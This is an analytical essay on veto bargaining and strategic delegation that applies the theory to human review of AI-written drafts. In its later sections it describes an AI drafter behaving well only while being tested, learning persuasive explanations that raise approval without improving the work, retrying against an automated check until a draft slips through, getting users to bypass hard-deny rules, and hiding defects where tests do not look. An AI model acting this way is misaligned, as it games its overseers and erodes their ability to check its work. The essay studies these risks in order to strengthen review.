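Even a visible order doesn't help the veto holder if it can cancel the order when an offer arrives. Suppose the delegate at 0.2 rejects an offer of 0.79, and the veto holder can dismiss the delegate without penalty and accept the offer itself. It would then lose 0.39 instead of 0.4, so it has a reason to dismiss the delegate. The proposer can therefore ignore the delegate.

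If dismissing the delegate costs the veto holder 0.1, perhaps in severance pay or embarrassment, it will dismiss the delegate only to accept offers up to 0.7. This cost works exactly like a penalty for backing down. A cost of 0.1 is enough to protect a delegate at 0.35, who accepts offers up to 0.7, but dismissal must cost at least 0.4 to protect the delegate at 0.2.

The veto holder might also keep the delegate but secretly change its orders. A delegate who cares only about following orders will not mind, but the delegate at 0.2 will, because an outcome of 0.6 is 0.2 worse for it than the status quo. The same outcome is 0.2 better than the status quo for the veto holder, which is just enough to compensate the delegate in full. A proposer that expects this will offer 0.6. The veto holder then loses 0.2 from the outcome and 0.2 in compensation, so it is no better off than without a delegate.

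A delegate that cares about the outcome is harder to bribe than one that doesn't. Each increase of 0.1 above 0.4 benefits the proposer by 0.1 and makes the delegate at 0.2 worse off by the same amount, so no bribe could leave both better off. A delegate with no interest in the outcome might accept a small bribe if it did not expect anyone to find out.

Renegotiation usually takes time or effort, which preserves part of the advantage. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics study a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with the buyer to renegotiate its contract with the seller. Because this causes delay, some of the commitment survives, and the seller always gains from delegation if the players are patient enough.

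Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, conclude from earlier research that secrecy and renegotiation reduce the value of delegation but do not eliminate it. They add that a seller can more credibly refuse to renegotiate if its delegate deals with many customers, or if several delegates do similar work for it. A reputation for never changing a delegate's orders would then be worth more to the seller than any one sale.

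A veto holder that can reconsider whether to delegate before every offer does worse than one that delegates permanently. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models a leader who faces a series of offers from another country and can either respond herself or let a diplomat respond. The diplomat's advantage over the leader is knowing how much an agreement would cost to carry out, rather than being tougher. At any given stage, the diplomat would accept a lower offer than the leader would, but only if that cost were low enough.

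If the diplomat rejects several offers, the leader infers that the agreement is expensive. In the case Kosterina emphasises, the diplomat is more eager than the leader to sign the most expensive agreements, so the leader then prefers to take over. The other country expects this and never raises its offers as high as it would if the diplomat were permanent. The leader therefore benefits from the diplomat only early in the talks.

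Kosterina's diplomat gets credit only for agreements she makes herself, and many real delegates have a similar incentive to agree. For instance, a house buyer's agent who is paid only if the sale goes through may behave like a delegate whose ideal point is further from the status quo than the buyer's. Before relying on a delegate to reject offers, a veto holder should check what the delegate earns if there is no deal.

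### When both sides send delegates

The proposer can delegate too, but a negotiator with more extreme preferences would not help it in the running example. Suppose the veto holder's delegate rejects anything above 0.4. The proposer wants a negotiator who would rather have no deal than settle for 0.4, but even someone with an ideal point of 2 instead of 1 prefers 0.4 to the status quo of 0. The proposer would have to give its negotiator instructions, such as an order to submit nothing below 0.6. If neither side's orders can be broken, the status quo stays.

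Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that when delegation contracts are public, suitable contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome of a game its only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could help one side without hurting the other. In the running example, every outcome from 0.4 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, so we cannot predict from this result which side delegation will favour.

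*Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) examines two countries that each choose a representative to negotiate for it. Each country divides its resources between something that benefits only itself, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. Without an agreement, each ignores the benefit to the other and spends too little on reducing emissions.

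The result depends on who decides each country's policy if the talks fail. If the leaders decide, both end up better off than without talks, because either could have secured at least that much by negotiating in person. But at least one of them does worse than if both had negotiated in person.

If the representatives decide, each leader gains by choosing somebody who cares less about emissions than she does. That representative would spend less on reducing emissions if the talks failed, so the other country has more to lose from failure and concedes more. When both leaders do this, the countries agree to spend less on reducing emissions than if the leaders had negotiated in person. Both leaders can even end up worse off than if there had been no talks.

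A veto holder should therefore let its delegate reject a proposal but not decide what happens afterwards. In the running example, a delegate at 0.2 that could set the policy after a rejection would choose 0.2. The veto holder would then lose 0.2, whereas it loses nothing if the delegate can only accept or reject.

### The cost of a rigid delegate

A delegate that cannot be overruled is a problem if the veto holder changes its mind. Suppose the veto holder appoints the delegate at 0.2, then learns that the project is more useful than it had thought and moves its own ideal point from 0.4 to 0.9. The delegate still rejects anything above 0.4, so the veto holder loses 0.5. Without a delegate, it would have accepted the proposer's offer of 1 and lost only 0.1.

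Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how likely the change is.

| Chance that the ideal point moves to 0.9 | Average loss with the delegate at 0.2 | Average loss with a bare veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The delegate at 0.2 is better than a bare veto if the chance of change is below 50%. If it is above 50%, the veto holder should appoint a milder delegate at 0.45, who would accept up to 0.9. With an 80% chance of change, the average loss would then be only 0.1.

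A delegate with its own preferences may be less rigid than one with fixed orders. If the news about the project moves the delegate's ideal point by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.7, it too will accept an offer of 1. But it will adapt only if it hears the news and cares about it for the same reasons as the veto holder. If the veto holder wants a quick agreement because of private money troubles, for example, the delegate's ideal point will probably not move.

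This kind of delegate also adapts to a worse status quo. If q falls to −0.3, the delegate at 0.2 will accept up to 0.7, and the veto holder loses 0.3. With a bare veto, the veto holder would have to accept 1 and lose 0.6. An order to reject anything above 0.4 would do better still if the proposer were willing to settle for 0.4, but would cause a damaging breakdown if the proposer insisted on a little more.

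The veto holder can limit these risks by appointing a delegate for one proposal at a time. The delegate's authority has to last until that proposal is settled, but the veto holder can then choose somebody else for the next one.

The veto holder can lose deals even if its preferences stay the same, because it does not know how much the other side would concede. Cai and Cont consider a seller who hires a delegate and sets a minimum price before either knows how much the buyer values the product. The delegate earns a commission only on the amount above the minimum, which gives the delegate a reason to hold out for a higher price. But the minimum also prevents sales to buyers who would have paid more than the product cost the seller but less than the minimum.

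In one of Cai and Cont's numerical examples, the minimum price prevents a deal 39% of the time and wastes about 16% of the possible gains from trade. Yet the seller's expected payoff is over 65% higher than without this commitment.

Cai and Cont describe a similar arrangement at American car dealerships. Salespeople typically earn 25% to 30% of the difference between the sale price and the invoice price. But manufacturers give dealers rebates and other payments, so the car costs the dealer less than the invoice price. A salesperson therefore has no reason to sell below the invoice price, even when the dealership would still make a profit.

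### Delegates in the laboratory

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders in an ultimatum game got a smaller share when they used delegates whose contracts the proposers could not observe. Proposers seem to have thought that a delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the opposite inference reasonable.

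One possible explanation is that proposers expect an insulting offer to anger a hired delegate less than it would anger the responder. If so, a veto holder with a natural reputation for spite could weaken its position by sending a professional. That veto holder would at least need to show the proposer why the professional has to refuse such an offer.

Proposers, by contrast, got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether or not they had to. A proposer in this game already makes a final offer, so it does not need a commitment device. Perhaps responders were less inclined to punish a proposer when a delegate had made the offer. If so, a veto holder should judge an offer the same way, whoever delivers it.

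The results for responders also contrast with Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, in which responders gained by committing to a minimum that proposers could see. The experiments differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of visibility, but together they suggest that a veto holder should not rely on a hidden contract.

Tough delegates don't always make the other side give way, even when the other side can see them. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. One contract rewarded only profit, and the other added a bonus for sales. In theory, the bonus makes a manager produce more, which should lead the rival firm to produce less, so both owners should choose it. The owners rarely chose the bonus contract, which was sensible because the managers did not behave as the theory predicted when their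 contracts differed.

Delegation may also make negotiations break down more often. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, observe that face-to-face bargaining works extremely well in laboratories but often fails elsewhere, and they attribute the difference to the use of agents in real negotiations. If they are right, a veto holder should expect delegation to cause some deals to fail even if it chooses a delegate with the right ideal point.

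### Representatives, insurers and central bankers

Voters electing a representative face the same choice as a veto holder appointing a delegate, but the value of a tough representative depends on the voting rule. Harstad (2010), in *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, argues that a representative attached to the status quo negotiates better, while an enthusiastic one is more likely to be included in the winning coalition. When decisions require a larger majority, fewer representatives can be left out, so voters have more reason to choose someone attached to the status quo.

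For example, suppose three districts all have an ideal point of 0.4, and one of them elects a representative at 0.2. If a proposal needs only two votes, the proposer can ignore this representative and pass 0.8 with the other two. If it needs all three, the proposer can pass nothing higher than 0.4. Under majority rule, a district might want a representative with a higher ideal point than its voters, especially if coalition members receive other benefits, such as local projects.

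Many people think national ministers in the Council of the European Union are more attached to the status quo than members of the European Commission or Parliament. This fits the theory, because the Council often requires unanimity or a large majority. But it is only weak evidence that voters choose tougher representatives on purpose, because ministers represent national governments, which may have their own reasons to resist further change at the European level.

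Kosterina finds that the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme are consistent with her model. The talks made little progress while the negotiators' views were close to the Supreme Leader's. Hassan Rouhani, who was less extreme, became president in 2013, and his government reached an agreement in 2015. This suggests that a milder delegate can end a stand-off, though it is impossible to tell from one case how much the new negotiators mattered compared with everything else that changed in those years.

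Insurance companies seem well suited to be tough delegates. Everyone knows that they have future claims to think about, and one customer cannot easily change this, so they can be convincing without showing the other side any special instructions. But an insurer may also refuse a settlement that its customer would have liked, because it cares more about future claims than the customer does.

Governments delegate monetary policy for a related reason. According to Segendorff, the main finding in this field, which he credits partly to Kenneth Rogoff, is that a central banker should care more about fighting inflation than voters do. Once people have agreed on wages expecting low inflation, voters may be tempted to allow more, and a stricter banker will resist. Protection from dismissal matters here, as it does for a veto holder's delegate. The formula for d does not apply, however, because a central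 banker sets policy instead of accepting or rejecting a proposal.

A negotiating mandate is a set of instructions from a parliament to its minister. Like the legal limits on American negotiators, it is most useful if parliament cannot change it before the talks end.

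## Thresholds and refusal records against AI drafters

All three tactics work by changing what the proposer expects to happen if it asks for too much. An AI drafter may have no such expectations, in which case a tactic that works on a supplier or a legislature can leave the veto holder worse off.

### When an AI drafter bargains

The bargaining model applies to an AI drafter only if the drafter, or the firm behind it, prefers a different outcome than the veto holder does, and its drafts depend on what it expects the veto holder to reject. Both conditions hold when a supplier uses an AI system to write its offers, because the supplier wants a higher price than the buyer does but will have the system ask for less if it expects a refusal. The supplier is the strategic proposer, and the system helps it predict the buyer's response and argue its case.

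An assistant that works for the veto holder is a harder case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the AI company's coding tool, describes an internal request for read-only access to billing. The company's AI model, Claude, chose a role with full administrative control for its draft, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model was counting on approval.

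A threshold hurts the veto holder when the drafter's errors don't depend on what the veto holder rejects. In the running example (q = 0, p = 0.4, c = 1), suppose drafts are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With a plain veto, the veto holder accepts everything up to 0.8 and loses 0.24 on average. If it binds itself to reject everything above 0.4, its average loss rises to 0.32, because it turns down drafts that were better than the status quo and gets no concession in return.

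A veto holder can find out which kind of drafter it has by setting the same task twice with the same stated limit, once with a reviewer who will enforce the limit and once without. An obedient drafter keeps to the limit both times, a strategic one keeps to it only when the reviewer will enforce it, and a third kind ignores it both times.

This test fails if the drafter can recognise it and behave well only while being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

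### When approvals train the drafter

Developers often train AI models by having people approve or reject the models' drafts, then making the kinds of draft that were approved more likely. This training can lead a model to draft the same terms a strategic proposer would offer, even if the model forms no expectation about the veto holder.

Suppose the drafter can write three drafts, which reviewers approve at different rates.

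| Draft | Chance of approval | Average reward if only approval counts | Average reward if approval counts in proportion to the draft's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the developer rewards only approval, training pushes the drafter towards 0.4, the veto holder's ideal point, which no strategic proposer in the basic model would offer. If the developer also rewards something that grows with the size of the draft, such as the amount of work finished, training pushes the drafter towards 0.8. Reviewers could then bring the drafter back to 0.4 by approving drafts at 0.8 less than 47.5% of the time.

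An AI drafter that anticipates the veto holder's decisions can respond to a credible threshold as soon as it learns of one. A drafter shaped only by past approvals may follow a stated limit as an instruction, but the penalty the veto holder would face for backing down doesn't affect what it drafts. Its behavior changes only after many rejections, and only if its developer uses them in training.

Those rejections can also train the drafter to keep writing 0.8 with a more reassuring explanation, when reviewers want something closer to 0.4. If the explanation raises that draft's approval rate from 60% to 96%, it beats the 0.4 draft even when only approval counts. A record of approvals does not distinguish drafts that were good from drafts that looked good. Rejecting more often will not fix this unless reviewers also check something the drafter cannot make look better than it is, such as whether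 the finished code does what it should.

### What reviewers let through

Anthropic reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of the model's requests for permission to act. As with presidential vetoes, a high approval rate does not prove that the veto has no effect, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the model proposes, so they do refuse when the decision is larger.

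An experiment provides better evidence because the experimenters chose what the veto holders saw. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

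Suppose a strategic drafter makes one proposal to such a veto holder, who notices an excessive request with some fixed probability and otherwise approves it. If the drafter asks for 1, its expected gain equals the probability that the veto holder doesn't notice. The veto holder can therefore enforce a threshold only if it gives the drafter at least that much.

| Chance of catching an excessive draft | Lowest threshold the drafter respects |
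|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 |
| 13.6% | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 89% | 0.11 |

A veto holder that catches 13.6% of excessive drafts cannot secure even the 0.8 that an attentive veto holder gets without any tactic. A penalty for backing down does not help, because this veto holder never notices that it has backed down.

The number of drafts matters as well as the reviewer's alertness. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

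By the end, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
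| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that the company merged changed much less, from 91% to 85%, so the approval rate alone would not have revealed the change in scrutiny. In Ali and colleagues' cherry-picking example, halving the share of proposals that the veto holder could evaluate also halved the value of its pledge to reject the rest. If written comments are a fair sign of evaluation, the share of proposals evaluated at this company fell by nearly half.

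He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that this measure misses many defects. The review figures also track only one company over time, without a comparison group. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which may have made reviewers reluctant to refuse any.

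Neither study measured whether the drafts changed as scrutiny weakened, so they show only that a strategic drafter could have taken advantage of the weaker scrutiny.

### Drafts that come with arguments

In most of the earlier models, the veto holder knows what it wants. Someone reviewing a technical plan often does not, and the drafter may supply the evidence. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the proposer both supplies the evidence and makes the proposal. Neither side initially knows the veto holder's ideal point. The proposer designs a study that will reveal something about it and must report the result truthfully.

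For example, suppose the veto holder's ideal point is 0.6 with 25% probability and 0.1 otherwise. Without a study, it will accept proposals up to 0.3. At 0.3, its expected loss is 0.225 whether it accepts or rejects.

The drafter can do better by proposing 0.6 along with a study. The study always recommends the proposal if the ideal point is 0.6, and recommends it half the time if the ideal point is 0.1. A recommendation raises the probability that the ideal point is 0.6 from 25% to 40%, which is just enough for the veto holder to accept.

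| What the drafter does | Drafter's average gain | Veto holder's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Offers 0.3 without a study | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Offers 0.6 with the partial study | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Runs the partial study first, then offers 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Offers 1 to a veto holder that has learned its ideal point | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The veto holder interprets the study correctly but still gains nothing, because the study provides only enough information to make it say yes. The veto holder would do better to run a complete test of its own, or to refuse any draft that comes without one. The drafter would comply, because 0.25 is better than nothing.

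Kim and colleagues show that the proposer never needs a study with more than a yes-or-no result if the proposer dislikes risk and the veto holder's loss grows with the square of the policy's distance from its ideal. The proposer's best study reveals nothing if the veto holder is sure to want some movement in the proposer's direction. It reveals something if there is enough chance that the veto holder wants to move the other way.

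Suppose the ideal point could be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the proposer's loss also grows with the square of the distance. Without evidence, the veto holder accepts nothing above the status quo. The proposer's best study reveals only whether the ideal point is above −1/3. The proposer can then get a proposal of 2/3 accepted two times in three. In half of those cases, the veto holder would have refused if it had known its exact ideal point.

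The result depends on the proposer committing to a study in advance and being unable to hide or alter the outcome. In the model, the proposer's unsupported claims have no effect because it would recommend its own draft whatever the facts. Software tests that the drafter cannot edit come close to meeting this condition, but the drafter's own summary of its work does not.

Real people may believe the summary anyway. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues for about eight hours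 each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

The advantage disappeared when an AI system had to write messages of human length at human speed. Without that restriction, the AI replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' replies 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

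In the example, suppose the drafter gives the same assurance every time and the veto holder trusts it as if it came from the study. The offer of 0.6 then always passes, and the veto holder loses 0.375 on average. It would lose only 0.225 by rejecting everything, so the plain veto no longer guarantees a result at least as good as the status quo.

The first three experiments measured only opinions on policy. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. Nobody in any of the experiments had a draft to approve, so the results do not show that an AI drafter can persuade a reviewer to approve one. If it can, even a small effect would matter. The veto holder's limit is 2p − q, so moving its ideal point p by 0.05 moves the limit by 0.1.

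An easy precaution is to cap the length of the case a drafter may attach to a draft. Waiting before deciding is less practical. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but few approvals can be delayed that long.

### Bluffs, automatic tests and laws

An AI drafter with access to a veto holder's past decisions might learn to predict future ones well, which would hurt veto holders who bluff. Suppose many veto holders pledge to reject anything above 0.4, but only half would do so. A drafter that cannot tell them apart offers everyone 0.4, by the earlier arithmetic for weak pledges. If it can identify the bluffers, it offers them 0.8 and offers 0.4 only to those who would hold firm.

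Veto holders that have bound themselves with a rule nobody can waive gain from being predictable, because the drafter will not mistake the rule for a bluff. If only 10% of veto holders would hold firm, a drafter that cannot identify them offers everyone 0.8, and the firm ones reject it and keep the status quo. A drafter that can identify them offers them 0.4.

The closest equivalent to such a rule in software is an automatic test, such as one that blocks the installation of code that fails a security check. It does not become less strict with use, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. But a drafter can keep trying. If a check misses 11% of excessive drafts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 30% with three attempts and 44% with five. A drafter aiming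 for 1 would still settle for 0.4 if it had three attempts, but not if it had five.

After blocking three attempts in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's tool goes back to asking the user. This stops the AI from searching at length for a gap in the check, but the user may be easier to get past than the check.

The person can often switch the test off, too. Anthropic describes certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the organisation, as "hard denies" that its automated check should never approve. A user who wants one of these can change mode or run the command by hand, so a drafter can get round the rule by persuading the user. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

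A test also covers only what somebody thought to measure. A drafter that can read the tests can write code that passes them and put the defects in whatever they don't cover, just as a supplier can meet a price limit by cutting quality.

A legal condition, such as a statutory ceiling on what a public body may pay, is harder for one official to waive. The drafter can read it, and a court can decide whether a contract complies. But courts are slow, and the wording is usually open to arguments that an AI drafter can produce with little effort.

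Some laws also require a threshold to be public but don't set its level. Anthropic (2026), in an announcement about its own framework, notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a limit helps outsiders see it, but the developer may still be free to change it.

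### A pledge its author could revise

Anthropic's framework shows how that can happen. It limits the company's own conduct and involves no AI drafter, but it was public and detailed, and outsiders have followed its revisions closely.

The first version, in September 2023, set AI capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version's requirement "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the requirement.

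The pledge had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was well chosen in one respect, because Anthropic did not control what its competitors did. But the company itself would have judged whether the exception applied.

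Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

The company said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

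In the bargaining model's terms, competition had made rejection worse, because a company that paused would fall behind. The same penalty for backing down could therefore make only a looser threshold credible. That penalty was mainly a loss of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges by AI laboratories worthless.

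The company can release itself from the pledge without any outside body's agreement, which was the pledge's weakest point on the earlier checklist for binding devices. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each change.

The company also had to decide for itself whether a model had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund point out that this created a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a higher level, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A reviewer who must justify every rejection but no approvals has a similar incentive to find that a draft is just within the limit.

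The pledge had some value. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the weak-pledge arithmetic, in which even a doubtful commitment can bring some gain. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, ended up fairly positive about the new version because they prefer an open revision to a promise the company would not have kept.

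By its own account, Anthropic met the requirements that were within its reach and rewrote the policy before it got to the levels where compliance might have been much harder. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July 2026, though readers cannot tell from the count alone whether they loosened anything. A proposer that reads such a history would expect a revisable threshold to hold only until it becomes hard to meet. Someone who sets a limit for AI drafters should therefore give the power to change it to people who neither approve the drafts nor gain from approving them.

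### Whether a refusal leaves a record

A veto holder can build a reputation only if the proposer knows about past rejections. A language model relies on its training and the text it is given, so a refusal on Monday affects Tuesday's draft only if the software has saved it or the developer has trained the model on it. Otherwise, the veto holder bears the loss from rejecting and gains no reputation.

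The veto holder can keep a log of rejected drafts and include it in what the drafter reads. But software may preserve approvals more readily than refusals. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. Users can also add standing prohibitions, and a veto holder that wants a reputation for firmness should add them instead of refusing the same thing each time.

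A record can also disappear when a new version of the AI drafter arrives. During the period He and colleagues studied, Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, and the company they studied replaced one coding tool with another. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, the veto holder lost at most 2.4 while it built its reputation. If a new version arrived every 20 proposals, the veto holder would have to rebuild its reputation each time and could lose up to 12. That is still much less than the 40 it would lose by always accepting 0.8, provided each new version learns from the veto holder's rejections.

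The new version might instead inherit a record through training, but that record would probably combine the decisions of many veto holders. Suppose 100 of them use the same drafter, which can offer everyone a plan at 0.4 or everyone a plan at 0.7, and which sees only how many accept. If at least 43 reject 0.7, the drafter does better with 0.4. But a veto holder that rejects 0.7 loses 0.4 instead of 0.3, and its single rejection will almost never change the drafter's offer, so each has a reason to accept and leave the refusing to others. If all of them accept, each loses 0.3, although by refusing together they could have got 0.4 and lost nothing.

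Anthropic gave much the same reason for ending its pledge, which was that a company that pauses alone bears the loss while the others carry on. An organisation can avoid this problem among its own reviewers by giving them the same limit and a shared log.

It must also stop drafts from going to the most lenient reviewer. In the earlier committee of five, the most lenient member would accept up to 1.2. If one signature is enough, the drafter gets its ideal point of 1, however firmly the other four refuse.

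The laboratory evidence for visible records does not cover AI drafters. The proposers in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment were human, and Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's computer players never changed their demands, so no record could have affected them. People might also be less inclined to punish a low offer from an AI drafter, as responders seem to have been when a delegate made the offer.

None of these experiments or reviewer studies directly tests whether a threshold or a record of refusals improves what an AI drafter proposes. Experimenters could pair the same drafter with veto holders who have a binding limit, a visible record of refusals or neither, and compare its first drafts. They would also have to check the quality of those drafts independently, in case the drafter had only learned to make them more persuasive.

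## Delegating the human veto when the drafter is an AI system

A person who approves an AI system's drafts may stop reading closely or believe a persuasive summary, so there is a good case for delegating the decision. The delegate could be a fixed program that checks stated conditions, another AI system instructed to reject anything over a limit, or a human institution such as an auditor.

Suppose a city lets an AI system draft its annual budget. The departments write the system's instructions and want spending to rise by 10%, so the system proposes the largest rise it predicts will pass. The council wants a rise of 4%. If it rejects the draft, last year's budget continues. Each percentage point is 0.1 on the scale of the running example, so q = 0, p = 0.4 and c = 1. If the council decides for itself, it will accept 8%. It wants a delegate that accepts 4% and nothing higher.

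### A program with a fixed limit

The simplest delegate is a program that rejects any budget with a rise above 4%. A human delegate would need an ideal point of 0.2 to have that limit, but a program has no ideal point, so the council can set its limit directly. The drafter can read the code, so if nobody can switch the program off, the drafter does best to ask for 4%, which is exactly what the council wants.

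As with a pledge about price alone, the drafter can shift the loss to something the limit doesn't cover. For example, the program would approve a budget that keeps the total at 4% but postpones road repairs, which frees money for the departments this year and adds 0.3 to both the council's loss and the drafter's gain.

A program makes good decisions only if somebody can write down most of what matters. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) compared simple programs with 17 openly available AI models as negotiators in 1,435 scripted disputes over matters such as refunds, bills and deposits. A delegate succeeded if it reached an agreement within its instructions, or walked away when none was possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. A careful rule-based program succeeded in 92% of the disputes, and the AI models in 6% to 75%. But Liu wrote the program with inside knowledge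 of the scenarios, and the test left out the leading commercial models.

A "hardball" program that never conceded reached agreement in only 3% of the same disputes, because the other side walked away after repeated demands it could not meet. The city's program would fail the same way if its limit were lower than the departments could accept.

A flood could cause such a failure even if the limit was sensible when the council set it. Suppose last year's budget has no money for repairs, so q falls to −0.3, and every budget that covers the repairs must rise by at least 5%. The program rejects them all, and the council loses 0.7. The council will then want to switch the program off. If it can do so by an ordinary vote, the drafter has a reason to present every year as an emergency.

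### Programs that read each other

Both sides can send programs, and each program may be able to read the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the basic concept for this situation, program equilibrium, in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by sending a different program while the other's stayed the same.

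The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player sends a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and defects otherwise. (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls these programs CliqueBots.) Two copies cooperate. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the programs no longer match, so the other one defects too and the player who switched ends up worse off.

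Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can support any outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it could guarantee by acting alone. In the city, that covers every rise from 0% to 8%, because either side can keep last year's budget on its own but can't secure anything better. The council's program could hold the rise at 4%. But the departments could send a drafter that reads the council's program and submits nothing unless that program would accept 7%. The council would then do best to send a program that accepts 7%. Readable code makes both sides' limits credible, so the council should fix its program before the departments fix theirs.

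Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. A program can avoid this by simulating the other program and copying its choice instead of comparing source code. With some small probability it cooperates without running the simulation, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

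The theory fits a short program better than it fits an AI reviewer, because nobody can tell what a large AI model will reject by reading its billions of numerical weights. The drafter could test drafts on a copy of the reviewer, but it would then also learn which excessive drafts the reviewer misses. The council could reduce this risk by publishing its limits and choosing at random which budget lines to examine more closely.

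### When two tough delegates meet

If the departments order their drafter never to submit less than 6%, and the program rejects anything above 4%, last year's budget continues. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to reduce the harm from such clashes, called a safe Pareto improvement. Before the delegates act, their principals agree to change the consequences so that both sides do better whatever the delegates do.

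*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each delegate can dare or swerve. The delegates' choices become tokens to which the agreement attaches new payoffs.

| What the delegates choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
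| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the delegates' options compare as they did before, and neither delegate has a reason to play differently. The two sides do not have to agree on who would have swerved, which is usually the hard part.

When at least one delegate swerves, the extra value comes from an option that gives the first side 8 and the second side nothing, so the second side would never choose it by itself. For example, if the first delegate dares and the second swerves, the second side takes this option and the first side pays it 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both delegates dare, the two sides choose at random between the old results of both daring and both swerving, with odds that give each side −2 on average.

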